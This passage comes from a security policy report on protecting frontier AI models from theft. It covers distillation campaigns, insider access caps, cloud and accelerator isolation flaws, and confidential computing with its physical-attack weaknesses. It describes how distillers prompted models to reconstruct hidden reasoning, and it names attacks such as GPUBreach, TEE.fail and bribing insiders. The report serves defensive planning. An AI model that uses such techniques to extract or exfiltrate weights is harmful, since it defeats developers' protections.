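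As with extraction, monitoring across accounts reduces privacy and casts suspicion on some honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. More than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent, so a flag justifies a closer look at an account but is a poor reason to close it automatically.

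No provider sees an entire campaign when it uses several companies' models and reaches them through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and the agencies want this to become general practice. SecureWorld points out that the agencies haven't specified who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. The companies would be exchanging information about customers with their direct competitors.

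Detection also has to be fast, because a provider can't take back its answers after closing an account. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic published its findings. Small campaigns may never be detected. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 59,000 answers for their mathematics student model, less than 0.5% of the number MiniMax allegedly collected.

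### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks are meant to limit the supply of false accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for students' accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said distillers exploited most often. These routes exist to make access easier for people with little money or an unusual need, so stricter checks burden those people most. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

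The checks work less well against resellers. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with other customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. If a reseller passes the identity check, the provider still doesn't know who is using the model. Requiring resellers to identify their customers would help with legitimate resellers, but the grey market that the agencies describe exists to avoid such rules.

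### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text is particularly useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer. Google gives users a summary instead of the full reasoning. This makes it harder for people, including programmers looking for an error and researchers studying the model's behaviour, to check how the model reached its conclusion.

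Distillers have tried to get around this protection. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later attempted something similar. A reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning but could still be good training material. The protection also depends on sound engineering. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces that might have made distillation cheaper.

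Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop distillers who use the model as a grader. They need only the grade, which may be a single number, because the student model's own attempts supply the rest of the training data. The provider can't hide the grade without making the model useless to honest customers who want it to mark essays or compare drafts.

### Making the answers less useful

The most contentious defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The agencies recommend subtle changes, and SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning and variations in style among the examples. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account. Google says its real-time defences can already reduce the performance of a student model.

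The provider's mistakes do more harm here than in simple monitoring. A wrongly suspected customer who loses an account can complain, but one who is given worse answers without being told may rely on them. The detector in the example above would put almost 100,000 honest customers in that position. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but evaluators run the same kinds of test thousands of times and can look just like distillers. Now that the practice is public, any heavy user might also wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

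A provider that alters answers to hinder distillation can limit the harm to legitimate customers by doing so only for accounts with several independent signs of distillation, and by changing only details that matter for training. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without affecting legitimate customers, but it had not published results showing whether this is possible.

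Just Security argues that none of these defences will be enough while distillers gain a lot and risk almost nothing. It proposes export restrictions on the companies, then financial sanctions if necessary. This could work better than deterrence usually does against hackers, because the accused are known companies that want foreign customers, investors and chips. It could also provoke retaliation, and China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan announced by the US government in April would frighten Chinese AI companies.

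### A profile that the tiers describe badly

In 2024, RAND estimated that even a leading intelligence service running a standard operation had at most a 40% chance of succeeding at distillation. Two years later, three companies and three government agencies described campaigns in which ordinary businesses had collected models' answers on a large scale.

The scores could still be right if success means a model as good as the original, which no published evidence shows any campaign has achieved. But they look too low if a cheaper and somewhat weaker rival counts as success, at least for an attacker with its own AI laboratory. The experts had only one row for both possibilities.

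The accused companies also fit the tiers poorly. According to Fortune, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, twice the most that RAND allows for an OC5 operation. The answers in its alleged campaign against Claude would have cost perhaps $170,000, which is within an OC3 budget. Its staff are very good at training models, and the alleged campaign didn't require them to break into a server. A planner would therefore place Moonshot with superpowers if ranking by money, but might place it with amateurs if ranking by demonstrated hacking skill.

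The attacker may be more than one organisation. In the alleged campaigns, resellers provided the accounts and the AI companies did the training. A crime syndicate could provide the accounts but would struggle to train a model, because it lacks chips and machine-learning staff. An AI company can pay for access. RAND's tiers are based on what one operation can do with its own resources, so they don't reflect how cheaply an attacker can buy the part it lacks.

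For distillation, a planner would do better to rank attackers by the strength of their starting model, their computing power and their ability to obtain accounts.

| Attacker | What it already has | What distillation could plausibly provide |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with some machine-learning knowledge | An open model, rented chips, one or a few accounts | Improvement in a narrow skill |
| Crime syndicate without AI specialists | Many accounts, little training expertise | Similar to an amateur, or income from reselling access |
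| Well-funded AI company | A strong model, many chips, skilled staff, access through resellers | A cheaper rival that is good enough for many customers |
| State with its own AI industry | Whatever its companies have, plus the power to direct them | At least what its best company could achieve |

These judgements rest on a few experiments and disputed cases, so they deserve less confidence than a score for password guessing. They still change which attacker tier is decisive. If the developer mainly fears a commercial rival, the decisive attacker is a well-funded AI company, even if the weights have SL5 protection. If it fears that someone will obtain the full abilities of its best model, the decisive tier depends on who can steal the weights, because distillation has not yet been enough to reproduce those abilities.

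A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff, so that nobody outside can distil it, or offer the most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked thoroughly. Both choices reduce revenue and shift the risk towards employees and researchers who have access.

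## Restricting researchers' access and counting copies of the weights

Many of a developer's own researchers need the weights, not just the model's answers. Most organisations can use a secret without showing it to many people, as when a bank's staff process payments without seeing the encryption keys that protect them. But researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) have to change its weights, and engineers who debug a training run look inside the model for numbers that have gone wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, examine individual weights and the intermediate results the model calculates from them.

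Common research tools give researchers more access than they need. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging and interpretability research exposes the full weights, so it fits none of the restricted interfaces that RAND recommends at SL3. To restrict access, a developer first has to find every copy of the weights, then work out who can read or duplicate each one, and then move people to narrower interfaces. If the developer starts with the interfaces, a dishonest researcher can use a copy that the new interfaces don't cover.

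### Finding every copy

A model that has just finished training already exists in many copies. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Staff make backups, and research teams make working copies that they mean to delete later. RAND warned that the security team may not know about all of these copies.

A late checkpoint is almost as valuable as the finished model. If a training run lasts 100 days, the checkpoint from day 95 has had 95% of the training. It may be more useful to someone planning misuse, because developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuned and compressed versions also belong on the list of copies, since they keep most of the model's abilities.

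Nevo and colleagues scored attacks through additional, less secure copies of the weights at 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. At an average technology company, they therefore gave a criminal group (OC3) a roughly even chance of getting closer to the weights through such a copy, and a standard state operation (OC4) a chance of more than 80%. The supporting cases involve other kinds of data. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of records on 17.5 million people. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access key gave access to more than the company intended. That is as much data as 38 copies of a 1 TB model, so size does little to protect a copy on an open server.

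RAND's rules on copies become stricter at each of the first three levels. At SL1, the developer trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices and systems. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, and the developer must either block unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy.

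Some developers may not meet even the SL2 rule. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected this to end as weights move into data centres. A developer with even one such laptop falls short of SL2, regardless of its other defences.

RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Many experts thought such traps were ineffective. An insider who already knows where the real copies are would have little reason to open a fake one.

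### Listing everyone who can reach a copy

Besides the researchers who work with a copy of the weights, the administrators who manage the servers and the engineers who maintain the code that loads the weights can also reach it. RAND treats any change to that code as sensitive in itself, because it could open a new way to the weights. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which companies keep for emergencies, administration and legal compliance. Someone in the legal department may therefore be able to use every encryption key while knowing little about security.

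At SL2, RAND lets the whole relevant development team have access, as long as the developer logs every use. It first sets numbers at SL3, where up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. (In another passage on SL3, RAND suggests 50 accounts for output-limited access, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

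Nevo's calculation in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris can show what these caps achieve. It assumes that each person has a 98% chance of staying honest. The table also gives the chance that a group includes at least two people willing to steal the weights, which matters if nobody can copy them alone.

| Group at SL3 | RAND's cap | Chance of at least one willing thief | Chance of at least two |
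|---|---|---|---|
| Output-limited access | 100 | 87% | 60% |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 | 64% | 26% |
| Ability to make copies | 20 | 33% | 6% |

If each person is 98% reliable, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance of at least one thief from 87% to 33%. If a theft takes two people, the chance that the 20 include at least two thieves is 6%. Two thieves who don't know about each other would also have to risk revealing themselves to a colleague. The 98% figure is probably too pessimistic for a well-run company. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one thief is about 10% among 100 people and 2% among 20, so careful hiring can matter as much as the size of the group.

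One of the main disputes among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that narrower interfaces make the choice much less stark, and its caps therefore put only the group that can copy the weights in the low tens.

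The dispute is partly about what counts as access. A company might list a researcher who can only send the model text and read its answers alongside one who can copy the file, although they do not pose the same risk. Letting only 20 people query the model would stop most research, but the same cap on copying the file might inconvenience very few people.

SL3 also requires that nobody keeps access permanently and that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Two-person approval is weaker against an intruder than against an insider, because someone who has broken into two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. To counter this, RAND's SL4 adds a delay (for example, 24 hours) before a change takes effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block it.

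Developers publish little about any of this. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, but leading developers rarely disclose how many people have that access. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether a developer meets RAND's caps.

### Giving researchers narrower access

RAND offers three kinds of restricted interface at SL3. The first lets researchers run any code in an environment with an output quota. The second is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed, and the third is an isolated room.

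With reviewed functions, researchers ask the server to perform specific operations with the weights but never read the weights themselves. In RAND's example for fine-tuning, one function takes the numbers that represent a text and returns the output of the model's final layer. A second takes gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input. Together, the two functions support a good deal of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

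The review has to consider the effect of repeated calls to a function. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which reveals almost nothing when called once but would reveal the whole model if called enough times. RAND also warns against a function that lets researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's output, since an engineer could use the scores to work out the weights.

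The first function in RAND's example gives researchers access similar to what Zheng, Chen and Dong later needed to recover a transformer block, which makes the example less reassuring. Their block was small, isolated and far simpler than a leading model, but a security team that approved such a function in 2024 has good reason to review it again.

Interpretability research is harder to fit into reviewed functions because researchers need results from the model's intermediate layers. An output quota would also limit this work. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its intermediate results take up about 1.3 MB per token at two bytes per number. RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month would cover roughly 760 tokens, or little more than a page of text. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the restricted environment and take out only the conclusions.

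The isolated room gives researchers the most freedom. They can run any code and see unlimited output, but only on machines with no network connection and no working external ports, and no electronic device may enter or leave. The room's security relies on how little information people can carry out in their heads or on paper. At 3 KB a page, a 100 GB copy of the weights would fill about 33 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail could hold the same copy, and RAND expects it to become harder to keep digital devices out. The room is also expensive and difficult to provide for a large team.

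A developer can reduce demand for all three interfaces by having researchers build and test their tools on a model whose weights are already public. Researchers would then need the protected model only for the final experiment. This won't work for questions about abilities that only the newest model has, and those are often the questions safety researchers most want to study.

### What people with access have taken

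Only the first two of the known cases involved the loss of weights, although reports may describe all the cases as leaks or thefts of AI technology.

| Case | Access the person had | What left the company's control | Were weights lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2023 | Meta's permission to download the model | The model | Yes |
| Miqu, 2024 | A job at a customer of Mistral | The model | Yes |
| Linwei Ding, convicted in 2026 | A job as a software engineer at Google | Thousands of pages of confidential documents | Not among the reported losses |
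| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A job at a contractor for Anthropic | Use of the model | No sign of it |
| Recorder at OpenAI, autumn 2026 | A job as an engineer at OpenAI | Possibly recordings of confidential meetings | No sign of it, according to OpenAI |

In the Llama and Miqu cases, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, so limiting how many of Meta's or Mistral's own staff had access would not have prevented the leaks. A developer therefore has to count the copies held by partners and customers, and treat the people who can read them like its own employees. RAND lists models that other organisations run on their own premises as a separate environment to protect.

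Ding's case shows what an ordinary employee can take without accessing the weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents he took described Google's AI supercomputers. Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

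RAND advises developers to warn staff that they will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. Ding's sentence may make that warning less frightening, since someone who expects to earn millions from stolen technology might risk a similar punishment. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Ding received one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

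In the Mythos case, people used a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum got access on the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced a limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

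If that is right, the contractor's access exposed the model's abilities but not its weights. Anthropic could also end the access by closing the accounts, which would not have stopped someone with a stolen copy of the weights. For similar reasons, RAND's SL3 benchmark bars outside services from accessing the weights.

In the newest case, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, 2026, about two days after it was installed. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having "no indications" that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to join meetings in that room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested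 for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). If the allegation is true, his job got him into the building, and he could reach the room without permission. A developer that lists access only by computer account would miss this kind of physical access. The case also shows how hard it would be to keep small devices out of an isolated room.

In the Google and OpenAI cases, the alleged targets were documents and conversations, which are much easier to remove than a large weight file. These cases don't prove that the weights are safe from staff, because they include only people whom someone noticed. An employee who quietly copied a checkpoint might not appear in any public record.

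### Few resources but much access

RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. That person might have an amateur's budget and no hacking skill, but neither limitation matters much if the job includes permission to copy the weights. The remaining obstacle is getting the copy out of the building or through the network unnoticed.

A planner can handle this by recording an attacker's resources separately from their starting access. For each group on the access list, the planner should ask what one member could take with $1,000 and a few days, which is roughly an OC1 budget. If that employee could take the whole model, they are the developer's decisive attacker, even if an outsider would need the resources of a state. If they could take only a few gigabytes of output, they would need either a great deal of time or outside help to steal the whole model.

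A developer can also exclude some insiders from its threat model. In May 2025 Anthropic limited the insiders covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to more dangerous models, to those who have no access to systems that process the weights and can't request it. The standard was not meant to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who do have such access, or insiders working for a state. These excluded employees have the shortest route to the weights. Stating the exclusion openly is useful because readers might otherwise assume that a standard aimed at criminal groups also covers employees, as SL3 does.

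### When a state or a gang recruits the insider

An outside group can get an insider's access by recruiting someone who has it or by getting its own candidate hired. Nevo and colleagues scored these two approaches very differently.

| Approach | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing, persuading or extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

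Bribery has at most a 20% chance of success at OC2 but a 60–80% chance at OC3, where it is as feasible as it is for a standard state operation. Placing an agent as an employee first becomes feasible at OC4. It takes much longer than bribery because the recruiter has to prepare a strong applicant. States that regularly place agents can use people they trained years earlier, since many employers look for similar qualifications. A developer that treats all recruitment as a state threat therefore puts bribery and extortion one tier too high.

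Loyalty offers limited protection because, as RAND points out, recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to share their concern about secrecy or the pace of AI development. Strict vetting also sometimes fails. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because of her views on US policy in Central America, spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

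The bribery scores assume an average technology company at SL1, where recruiting one suitable person may be enough. Two-person approval may help less than it seems to. If a crime syndicate has a 70% chance of recruiting each of the two people it needs, and the attempts are independent, it recruits both 49% of the time. That would still earn a score of 3, so the rule alone wouldn't put the attack out of OC3's reach. However, approaching a second employee does give another person the chance to report the bribery attempt.

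RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore includes training on what to report, background checks for all staff, and new screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The finding also implies that in most cases nobody noticed anything, so a developer can't rely on colleagues to catch a thief.

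Even after an arrest, it can be hard to tell whether an insider acted alone. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court has not ruled on the charge.

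A developer must choose its restrictions long before it could know whether an employee is working for a state. A recruited researcher may have an intelligence service's equipment and patience, so an output quota that would frustrate a lone thief may only delay a state. Against this threat, RAND's SL4 benchmark includes occasional integrity tests for staff, a ban on digital devices near the weights, and guards and electronic checks that stop even two employees from reaching the machines without further approval.

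## Protecting weights on shared cloud and accelerator hardware

When a developer runs its model on rented machines, the cloud company's employees become insiders too, although the developer neither hired nor vetted them. Encryption protects the weights in storage, because a thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key. But a chip has to calculate with the weights to run the model, and methods for calculating with data that stays encrypted are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The server therefore decrypts the weights and keeps them in the accelerators' memory while the model is in service.

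### Who can reach the weights while they are in use

Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 183 GB of usable memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least six B200s and probably takes up a whole server of eight. A developer with 1,000 such servers has 1,000 decrypted copies of its model in accelerator memory, perhaps in several countries, and an inventory that lists only files would omit all of them.

On an ordinary server, these copies are readable to anyone with enough control over the machine. A developer that rents its servers therefore has to trust several groups:

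- The cloud company's staff. Even if they can't log in to a customer's machine, they may be able to duplicate it or change its security settings through the cloud's administration tools.
- The makers of the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.
- The makers of the drivers and firmware that control the accelerators.
- Other tenants, meaning customers who share the machine and could read the weights if the isolation fails.
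- The guards and technicians who control or have physical access to the machines.

The government of the host country also belongs on this list, because its police may need only a warrant to enter a data centre that a foreign state would have to raid by force.

Some cloud companies limit their own access to customers' machines. Amazon designed its Nitro System so that none of its operators can get into a customer's machine, and an outside firm reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that it is hard for customers to check such promises themselves.

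### Failures of isolation between customers

The simplest failures involve leftover data. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reported that some graphics chips did not clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion parameters left about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct its answer. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, listed chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected. The researchers did not find the problem on Nvidia devices, which leading developers use heavily. AMD planned a new operating mode to prevent the leak, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the fix for its version of Linux as deferred in July 2024.

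Two similar failures came to light at the cloud company Cloudflare in autumn 2026. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 155 answers from a model on Cloudflare's service included text from other customers' requests. All 155 answered prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, too long for the memory Cloudflare had set aside. Cloudflare had known about the mismatch before launch but expected the software to reject such prompts. The leak lasted two weeks, until Cloudflare fixed it on September 9. In the other case, outside researchers found that customers of Cloudflare's container service could read data earlier customers had left on disk. Cloudflare has also fixed this flaw (Cloudflare, 2026).

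Both leaks from language models exposed text, not weights. A service can prevent such leaks by erasing memory before giving it to another user. Cornelißen explains that software for running models commonly just overwrites old data instead, because that is faster.

Failures in the isolation software itself are more serious because they can expose another customer's model files. AI hosting services let customers run their own models, and a model can contain code, so every customer can already run code inside the service. The cloud security company Wiz examined three such services and found that Hugging Face customers could have reached other customers' models. It reported similar problems at Replicate.

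The third was SAP's AI Core. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the company's researchers started with an ordinary customer account and gained administrator control of the service, including access to other customers' private models and passwords. They reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP's first fix, in February, lasted 12 days before Wiz found a way around it, and SAP had fixed everything by mid-May. No customer data was compromised. The main problem was that SAP's internal systems trusted anyone already on the network. Wiz thought a second check there could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

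In 2025 Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many cloud companies use to connect accelerators to containers. Containers keep programs apart while they share an operating system. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that a malicious container could take over the whole machine, including other customers' models. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7 and scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz had won $30,000 for it at a hacking competition, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. That is above RAND's budget for an OC2 operation and well within its budget for OC3, although a competition prize is only a rough guide to what a criminal would pay.

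### Faults in accelerator memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electrical charge. Very heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for years, but on accelerators they had used it only to corrupt other users' data.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program on a shared accelerator could read the card's entire memory, including another program's secret keys and the weights of a language model. The program could then take over the host computer, so the problem also affects machines with only one customer. Output-limited environments in which researchers run their own code next to the weights rely on the same isolation between programs.

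The experiment has important limits. Lin and colleagues used the RTX A6000, a workstation card, with its error correction switched off. They found two cloud companies that rent out such cards with error correction off by default, because it can slow a card by up to 10% and takes up 6% of its memory. Nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack on the type of memory used in server-class accelerators, which run leading models. Google paid the team $600 for the report. *GPUBreach*, from heise online, notes that Google sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome, and infers that the company doesn't consider the danger very great.

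Error correction is only a partial fix. In August 2026 researchers announced GPUThor, an attack that overwhelmed error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, relayed Nvidia's advice to combine error correction with a separate barrier that limits which parts of the host's memory an accelerator can reach. Nvidia also recommends data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem.

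None of these findings yielded a frontier model's weights. The closest results were access to customers' private models at hosting services and the weights that Lin and colleagues read in their own laboratory. Leading models also fill whole servers, so a hostile tenant has little chance of sharing the hardware. As with extraction, though, a successful thief would have had no reason to publish, so thefts may have gone unreported.

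### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to take the cloud company off the list of people a developer has to trust. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The server starts a sealed-off area, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never hold, and disables the tools that programmers normally use to look inside a running program.
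3. As the enclave's software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the result. This signed proof, called an attestation, can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service, along with a new public key that it has just created.
5. The key service compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
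6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model, with the accelerators inside the same protected boundary.

An administrator who looks at the machine's memory sees only scrambled data. If someone replaces the approved program with one that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

The developer still has to trust the approved program, which handles the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect its source code and independently build exactly the same file from it, which would show that nobody had added anything during the build. When a flaw turns up in an old version, the developer has to remove that version from the approved list, or the key service will keep sending it keys.

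The location of the key service matters just as much. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rules for releasing keys, and the cloud company could bypass those rules. A developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, which is harder to build well, or inside the enclave. SL4 and SL5 effectively require running it inside the enclave, because the key must never leave the protected hardware. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

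Their design protects a model only while it is answering requests, so an unprotected backup or a decrypted copy left over from training would defeat it. They suggest that developers of SL4 and SL5 models either destroy such copies or train inside an enclave from the start, so that even their own staff never have the weights in readable form.

### Speed and readiness

In mid-2024, when RAND's experts judged confidential computing not yet ready, Nvidia's main accelerator, the H100, only partly supported it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts data sent from the main processor but not data in its own memory, and does not protect direct links between H100s. The next generation, Blackwell, added both protections.

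Confidential computing now slows a well-configured service only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off.

| Use of the B200 server | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Answering requests, badly configured | 30–40% |
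| Training | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the calculations run at full speed. Encrypting a command from the main processor to an accelerator adds about 12 microseconds. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with protection, but bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange large amounts of data. A 100-day training run would take 10 to 15 days longer, which may matter more to a developer in a race than the price of the extra computing time.

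Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, although Nvidia has reported a similar result for inference. They tested a single server, so their figures don't cover models spread across several. They also measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100's security protections, found that Nvidia had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge easily whether the system met its goals. A planner who relies on these protections is therefore partly relying on Nvidia's own claims about them.

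### What physical access can defeat

Experiments since 2025 have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections cheaply. The first attack, Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, its discoverers thought rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians or police could use such an attack, or that someone could tamper with memory modules before delivery.

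In October 2025 another team announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on current server memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The researchers obtained the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations, so they could make an unprotected machine look protected. This also undermines the protection of Nvidia's accelerators, which depends on that of the main processor.

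DDRop followed in September 2026. The attack's hardware costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers, from three European universities and Google, read a protected program's memory on an up-to-date Intel system. They also altered the fingerprint of a program they controlled so it would pass as trusted. They showed some results only with Intel's default settings. As with TEE.fail, the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

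Software updates are unlikely to stop physical attacks like TEE.fail soon. In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) said such attacks were outside the scope of their products, and AMD said it planned no fix. Their position is defensible for customers who mainly worry about other tenants. But RAND requires SL4 enclaves to include protection against physical attacks, so a developer can't meet that benchmark with these processors alone. It also has to control who can open a server, using locked enclosures, cameras and guards, and check hardware before installing it.

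Those precautions help only if the weights go to a guarded machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. Attestation proves which software a machine is running but not where the machine is, so an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer therefore needs independent evidence of which building a machine is in before releasing a key to it.

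### Why a leaked key can be worse than a slow leak

Many of RAND's experts thought that side channels, such as a machine's power use or the time a task takes, were too slow to leak a model's full weights, and simple arithmetic supports this view. At 100 bits per second, a 1 TB model would take more than 2,500 years to leak, and a copy compressed to 100 GB would take about 250 years.

An encryption key is often only 256 bits long, so it would leak in under three seconds at the same rate, and in less than five hours even at one bit per minute. A thief who has the key also needs the encrypted weights, but developers may keep those in ordinary cloud storage because they consider encrypted files safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could steal the encrypted file first and wait years for a chance to decrypt it. The file therefore needs strong protection too, including limits on outbound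 data. Developers should also avoid using one key for many copies.

Nvidia's confidential mode disables precise timers and performance-measuring tools to reduce the risk from side channels. This also makes it harder for the developer's own engineers to find out why a model is running slowly.

Some leaks from shared machines are too fast for the argument about speed to apply. LeftoverLocals exposed 181 MB per query, and the program in the GPUBreach experiment could read the GPU's memory directly. An attacker who found weights in memory exposed this way would be limited mainly by how fast they could move the data out of the data center.

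### Dedicated machines, enclaves and isolated networks

RAND's benchmarks call for dedicated machines at SL3, confidential computing at SL4 and an isolated network at SL5. A developer at SL5 would use all three.

| Measure | Who loses access | Who could still reach the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines (SL3) | Other tenants | Cloud administrators, technicians, anyone who breaks into the machine | The developer pays for idle capacity |
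| Confidential computing (SL4) | Cloud administrators, anyone who controls only the operating system or hypervisor | People who can tamper with the hardware, makers of the chips and the approved program | Slower training, complicated key management |
| Isolated network (SL5) | Most remote attackers | People on site, suppliers who deliver tampered equipment | Unsuitable for serving the public |

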